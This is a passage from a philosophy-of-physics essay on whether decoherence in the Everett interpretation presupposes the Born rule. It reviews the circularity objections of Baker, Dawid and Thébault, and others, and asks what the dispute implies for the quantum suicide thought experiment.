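The comparison shows that a weight needn't be a probability, but it is less clear that the comparison gives the Everettian what they need. The centre of mass belongs to one ball with one trajectory, whereas the decohered state of Hyperion contains many trajectories. Franklin sees no good reason to believe that there are branches on which Hyperion behaves differently. Even if there are, Franklin says, the moon we observe still emerges from the quantum state, and this is enough to refute the charge of circularity. That may be so for someone who already knows which moon we observe, but Baker is asking how someone who has only the quantum state could know which parts of it to treat as moons.

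### Resemblance to a classical world

Dawid and Thébault argued in 2015 that the decision-theoretic approach is worse than circular. The Born rule that Wallace derives applies only to agents on branches that are already separate. To ignore interference, they argue, one needs a stronger rule that assigns probabilities to every part of the quantum state, including parts that aren't branches and contain no one who could bet. But Wallace holds that probability in the Everett interpretation comes only from the decision-theoretic argument. If he assumed the stronger rule from the outset, it would already tell agents how to bet, and his theorem would be superfluous.

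Franklin agrees that decision-theoretic probability can't apply to interfering terms. The disagreement is about whether anything other than probability could justify dropping them.

In their 2015 paper, Dawid and Thébault also accuse Everettians of "ontological prejudice" for dropping interference terms because of their low weight while keeping branches whose weight is just as low. If a laboratory measures 56 electrons in the state of the opening example, the branch on which all 56 are up has a weight of $(2/3)^{56}$, or about $1.4\times10^{-10}$. This is lower than the weight of the cross terms in the illustration, yet Wallace's axioms require that branch to exist. Dawid and Thébault find it plausible that real interference terms are far smaller than even the least likely branch, but they think Wallace can't use this reply, because without a definite number of branches there is no lowest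 weight to compare with.

Franklin's account offers a better answer. We keep the all-up branch because it evolves independently and neglect the interference terms because they hardly affect anything else, so the two decisions don't both depend on weight. However, whether an interference term has a negligible effect on a branch depends on the branch's size. A term with a weight of $10^{-10}$ makes little difference to a branch with a weight of one half, but it could overwhelm an equally small branch. Greaves raised this possibility in her footnote about interference between branches of extremely low amplitude. If such interference occurs, Franklin's criterion would count the larger branches as worlds and might exclude the smallest.

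In *Decoherence and Probability*, Dawid and Thébault (2025) raise a more general objection to Wallace, Saunders and Franklin, who all start from the fact that a decohered state closely resembles a classical model. But quantum theory permits interference, which the classical model forbids, and a small number in the equations doesn't show that interference is physically insignificant. The number might be small only because of how someone chose to parameterise the theory. One has to know what the quantity means in the full theory before saying which simpler theory approximates the full one.

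Franklin's driven oscillator illustrates the difficulty. The classical solution is a probability distribution over where a particle is likely to be if random jolts disturb it, and the Wigner function comes to resemble this distribution. To conclude that the Wigner function's small values are unimportant, one has to assume that they mean something like what small values mean in the classical case.

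Dawid and Thébault concede that this kind of resemblance would be good evidence if quantum mechanics were new and nobody knew how to interpret it. Physicists often reason this way, and often successfully. But the debate about Everett is about what the theory means, and Dawid and Thébault don't think a resemblance to another theory can settle that. An Everettian could stipulate that the quantum state has the same empirical meaning as the classical model it resembles, but that would be an extra postulate, and Everettians usually say their interpretation needs none.

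Dawid and Thébault's own proposal also uses the Wigner function, which gives the correct statistics for position and for momentum separately but can take negative values, so it can't be an ordinary probability distribution over both. They suggest treating its size as a weighting of possibilities from the start, while leaving open what the weighting means. In models of decoherence, the function becomes positive everywhere after a finite time. If one also ignores differences too fine for the measurement in question, the weighting behaves like classical probability. They don't present this as a solution to the measurement problem, and they allow that a many-worlds theory could adopt it. But the proposal assumes a link between size and possibility before there are any branches, which is close to what Baker meant by "some similar rule".

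### Isolated branches that need not be classical

Steeger and Read quote a 2019 sequel to the analysis of Wallace's proof, in which Mandolesi raised a further difficulty. Without the Born rule, Mandolesi writes, branches "might be nothing like our world", and might lack complex structures or behave erratically. Decision theory needs agents whose actions have the consequences they expect, and those branches might contain no such agents.

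Steeger and Read respond by separating two questions that Everettians usually answer together: whether a branch is isolated from the others, and whether it looks classical. They define isolation without mentioning probability. Take a branch that carries record $i$ at one time, $\alpha$, and record $j$ at a later time, $\beta$. Its state is

$$\Psi_{ij} = P_j\,U(\beta,\alpha)\,P_i\,U(\alpha,t_0)\,\Psi(t_0)$$

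From right to left, the initial state evolves until $\alpha$, $P_i$ picks out the part with record $i$, that part evolves until $\beta$, and $P_j$ picks out the part with record $j$. The branching criterion is that for each later record $j$, only one earlier record $i$ gives a nonzero state, which means that branches split but never merge. A branch can satisfy this criterion even if the devices on it are in superpositions of different readings.

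The chances then follow from symmetry. Suppose an electron has equal amplitudes for up and down. If one swaps up with down, along with the matching readings and environmental records, the total state stays the same but the two branches change places. Steeger and Read assume that the chances in an isolated system depend only on that system, and that states related by such a symmetry have the same chances. Each branch must then have a chance of one half. They turn to classicality only after deriving the chances. An Everettian can then say that nobody sees non-classical branches because they are improbable.

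This version also avoids another of Mandolesi's objections, which concerns the erasure step in Wallace's proof. If successors on two branches with the same reward erased their records simultaneously and ended in the same state, the total evolution would bring two orthogonal states together, but the Schrödinger equation preserves the distance between them. The successors could erase their records at different times, but Steeger and Read find this requirement hard to motivate. They prefer to drop erasure, since their argument only needs the two branches to be symmetric.

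Steeger and Read therefore have a good answer to Mandolesi, but Baker's problem already arises in the branching criterion. They acknowledge that a state strictly meets this criterion only if one idealises the environmental records as exactly orthogonal. With real records, a later branch receives a large contribution from one earlier branch and a tiny but nonzero contribution from another. The criterion would therefore find no isolated branches in Baker's model if applied exactly, and applying it approximately requires a judgement about which contributions are small enough to ignore.

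They model their idea of isolation partly on electrostatics, where physicists treat a group of charges as isolated if distant charges exert almost no force on it. Neglecting that force makes the predicted position of each particle only slightly wrong. A cross term, however, adds to the state a low-amplitude component in which the pointer is somewhere else entirely. An Everettian who calls this a small error still needs a reason to discount low-amplitude components.

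## What does the dispute imply for quantum suicide?

In the quantum games described so far, the agent has a successor on every branch. In the quantum suicide thought experiment, the experimenter's survival depends on a measurement with two equally weighted results, so the experimenter survives on one branch and dies on the other. Some people infer that an Everettian should expect to survive, because no successor will experience the other branch.

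Philosophers use quantum suicide to test theories of probability, and many prominent Everettians reject the inference. Baker uses it to work out what measurement outcomes are, and it is his reason for treating them as classes of branches in his circularity argument.

### Weights that sum to one half

Baker wants to rule out, among other accounts, the uncertainty about successors that Wallace took over from Saunders. Supporters of this account argue by elimination. Expecting no further experiences makes little sense, because each successor has the psychological continuity that normally counts as survival. Expecting to live all the successors' lives makes no sense either, since nobody can live several lives at once. They conclude that uncertainty is the only remaining option. Greaves replies that someone who knows all the physical facts has nothing left to be uncertain about, and instead treats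 the weights as degrees of care for successors.

Both accounts assign probabilities to future people, or to classes of them, such as all the successors who see "up". In quantum suicide the only successors are on a branch of weight 0.5. If outcomes are successors and the Born rule holds, the probabilities of all the outcomes sum to 0.5, and the rule gives the other 0.5 to something that isn't an outcome. Baker points out that such probabilities expose an agent to a guaranteed loss. An agent who gives the only possible outcome a probability of 0.5 will accept 50 cents in exchange for a promise to pay a dollar if that outcome occurs.

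Dividing by 0.5 would bring the total back to one, but it would also give survival a probability of one, which contradicts the Born rule. Baker rejects this option because the Deutsch–Wallace theorem was supposed to establish that rule. He says an Everettian can't dismiss the case as exotic, because every real experiment has some very low-weight branches on which the observer doesn't survive.

A third account places the uncertainty after the measurement, when the observer hasn't yet seen the result. Baker replies that an observer who can wonder about the result of this experiment must be alive, and can therefore work out what it was. Greaves had suggested linking earlier decisions to this later uncertainty through a reflection principle, under which agents should decide now as they would later if they had learned nothing new. The principle doesn't cover this case, because observers who notice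 they are still alive have learned something new.

### Caring about branches

Baker proposes instead, crediting Myrvold, that probability measures how much an agent cares about what happens on a class of branches, whether or not the agent has a successor there. People have preferences about what happens after they die, which is why they write wills. An agent can therefore assign a utility to the branch where the agent dies, multiply it by the branch's weight, and add the product to the weighted utilities of the other branches. The weights of the branch classes for all possible results always add up to one. This keeps Greaves's idea that the agent cares without being uncertain, but the agent cares about branches instead of successors.

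Baker doubts that uncertainty about branches could play the same role. Wallace had proposed that the people who will live on different branches already exist before the split and share a body until then, so each can wonder which one they are. Baker compares this to someone who will wake twice, with amnesia in between. On waking, this person can wonder whether it is the first time, but the question can't arise before the first awakening. He argues that, in the same way, nothing before the split could make "I am on the up branch" true or false.

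Saunders disagrees, because he thinks a person can be a whole history that extends into the future, even if nothing yet distinguishes it from other histories. He also describes a weaker uncertainty that requires no ignorance. An agent who knows that several outcomes will occur can't prepare fully for one without being unprepared for the rest. The agent should therefore act like someone who doesn't know what will happen, and take out insurance. This account seems to pass Baker's test, since life insurance is useful precisely on the branches where the policyholder has died.

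Only part of Baker's circularity argument assumes that outcomes are branches. He needs this assumption to reject B2 as a category error, because B2 assigns a probability to something within a branch, and his discussion of B1 also refers back to it. His charge that quantum games presuppose branches doesn't depend on the assumption, since Wallace himself attaches payoffs to readings in the decoherence basis. Someone who finds the suicide case unconvincing therefore still has to answer that charge.

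### One choice in numbers

Suppose that surviving with a prize has a utility of 10, the branch with the death has a utility of −100, and declining to take part has a utility of 0. An agent who cares about branches in proportion to their Born weights values taking part at

$$0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times(-100) = -45$$

and declines. An agent who counts only survivors values it at +10 and accepts. Now let $c$ be the share of the agent's care that goes to the branch with the death. Taking part is then worth

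$$10(1-c) - 100c = 10 - 110c$$

which is negative whenever $c$ is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The case against taking part therefore doesn't need the exact Born rule. Even the hundredth-root rule, which caused trouble for the cross terms, gives −45 here, because it treats equal weights equally.

An Everettian who has only shown that death branches deserve some care can decline quantum suicide, but can't yet decide whether to take everyday risks such as a medical operation. If an operation has the same three utilities and the patient dies on branches with a total weight of 1 per cent, its value is +8.9 under the Born rule but about −44 under the hundredth-root rule.

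Baker thinks his account has a drawback: it seems to exclude hedonists who hold that only subjective experiences can have value for an agent, and he finds it inelegant for a scientific theory to require a particular view of value. The drawback may be smaller than he suggests, because a hedonist can give the branch with the death a value of zero and still include its weight in the calculation. Declining then has positive value, because it leads to years of further experience. If declining is worth 100 and surviving with the prize is worth 110, taking part is worth 55, which is again 45 less than declining. Papineau, in *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat* (2003), argues more generally that choices depend on relative utilities, so death is bad as long as it is worse than the alternative. He adds that if hedonism did justify ignoring one's death, it would do so in a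 single world too.

### The case for expecting survival

Papineau was replying to Peter Lewis, a philosopher of physics who objected in *What Is It Like to Be Schrödinger's Cat?* (2000) that the many-minds theory, and by extension many worlds, implies that people should accept such risks. As Papineau reports the argument, the usual quantum probabilities apply when the agent has a successor for every outcome. When some outcomes have no successor, the agent should ignore them and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

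Papineau sees no reason to rescale. He thinks the agent should be guided by the probability that holds on the agent's branch at the time of the decision, which is 50 per cent. Afterwards the survivor can be certain of having survived, but that doesn't justify the same certainty beforehand. He would make one exception, if conscious minds were what divided the quantum state into branches, because then there would be no branch without a mind and so no death branch to care about. But on views that rely on decoherence, a branch can exist with no one alive to experience it.

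In *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a 2001 lecture published in 2004, the philosopher David Lewis reached a conclusion similar to Peter Lewis's. In a passage quoted in *Expecting Immortality* (2007), he argues that nobody should expect the experience of being dead to any degree, because there is no such experience. He found the consequence terrifying, since someone who always survives on some branch need not stay healthy there. According to Papineau, David Lewis took this as a reason to wish the theory false, but not as a reason to believe it false.

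Lewis's premise is true, but it doesn't settle what to expect. *Expecting Immortality* suggests that one might also expect in a negative sense, by not expecting further experiences. The person always survives on some branch but dies on a great many others. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, Papineau (2004) likewise replies that Everettians have a coherent account of probability and that the difficulties Lewis raises are insubstantial.

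Wallace also rejects the expectation of survival in *The Emergent Multiverse*. He sees no good reason to make an exception for death, and argues that anyone who prefers certain life to certain death must also prefer life on high-weight branches and death on low-weight ones to the reverse. He concedes that this argument is not conclusive, because death is philosophically complicated. The physicist Max Tegmark, who had defended the inference in 1998, later concluded that an experimenter should expect only the normal probability of survival.

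O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, argues that this position requires more assumptions than it appears to. He considers only idealised cases, in which death immediately follows branching. In his view, Everettians such as Wallace, Papineau and the physicist Sean Carroll must accept a strong notion of personal identity, accept objective facts about value, or admit that there is no fact about whether to expect survival. Papineau, for example, denies that surviving would be evidence for many worlds, because the survivor learns "I am the survivor" and not merely that someone survived. O'Brien replies that if psychological continuity is all there is to identity, "I am the survivor" is a tautology.

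That is a serious difficulty for an argument about who the survivor is, but Baker's account doesn't depend on who anyone becomes. It only requires an agent to care about how things go on each branch. The other problem O'Brien raises is harder to avoid for someone who claims that every rational agent must care about the branch where the death occurs, but it doesn't arise for an agent who already cares about that branch.

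### Uncertainty just after branching

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), Sebens and Carroll revive the idea that uncertainty comes after the measurement. A measuring device at room temperature decoheres in less than $10^{-20}$ seconds, whereas a human thought takes tens of milliseconds. So for a short time, several copies of the observer are in identical mental states, each on a different branch. Even a copy who knew the entire quantum state wouldn't know which branch it was on.

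To work out what the copies should believe, Sebens and Carroll assume that changes elsewhere shouldn't affect an observer's beliefs about a local system, as long as they don't create or alter any copies outside it. Suppose that one display shows a heart or a diamond and a second shows a club or a spade, depending on the result of a measurement. Compare two ways of wiring the second display:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \sqrt{1/2}\,|\text{heart}\rangle|\text{club}\rangle + \sqrt{1/2}\,|\text{diamond}\rangle|\text{spade}\rangle$$

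$$\text{(2)}\quad \sqrt{1/2}\,|\text{heart}\rangle|\text{spade}\rangle + \sqrt{1/2}\,|\text{diamond}\rangle|\text{club}\rangle$$

Rewiring the second display shouldn't change the probability of a heart on the first, so the first branch of (1) is as probable as the first branch of (2). For someone who asks about the second display, the first is irrelevant, so the probability of a spade shouldn't change either, and the second branch of (1) is as probable as the first branch of (2). The two branches of (1) are therefore equally probable. For unequal amplitudes, Sebens and Carroll divide the branches into parts of equal amplitude, much as Wallace does.

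Their general rule for observers who can't tell their situations apart is

$$P(\text{being observer } i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of the branch that observer $i$ inhabits. Since the sum includes only observers, the probabilities always add up to one, even if some branches are empty. This avoids Baker's complaint about the total but makes the result of quantum suicide depend on timing. If both copies exist for a moment after the split, each should give itself a 50 per cent chance of being on the branch where it will die. With no delay at all there is only one observer, and the rule gives $0.5/0.5 = 1$.

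Sebens and Carroll regard measurements without a delay as atypical but perhaps possible. They argue, for ordinary bets, that if a decision is right for every delay, however short, it would be very odd for it to be wrong when there is no delay. The same reasoning supports declining quantum suicide with or without a delay. This is plausible, but it extends their account to a case in which nobody on the death branch is ever uncertain. Baker's example therefore doesn't refute the account, but it shows that self-locating uncertainty alone can't explain why an agent should care about a branch that never contains an observer.

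Sebens and Carroll give a more modest answer to the circularity charge. They point out that inner products and partial traces are well-defined mathematics before anyone interprets them as probabilities. They also justify describing a subsystem by a reduced density matrix without appealing to measurement statistics, because the matrix is enough to determine how the subsystem evolves when isolated. These replies address Zurek's version of the objection. To Baker's version, they reply that their probabilities are epistemic, whereas the question of how the quantum state gives rise to worlds and people is primarily metaphysical. They offer no new answer to that question and assume that someone can find one. If a non-probabilistic account of branching succeeds, their derivation can use it, but until then Baker's objection applies to them too.

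If Baker is right that decoherence yields branches only by using a probability rule, the argument for expecting survival fails, because it assumes that the state has already divided into a branch with a survivor and a branch without one. The 50 per cent figure and the 1/11 threshold depend on the same assumption. The theory would then give no guidance about the choice, and so no reason to discount the risk of death that, on any ordinary view, the experiment carries.
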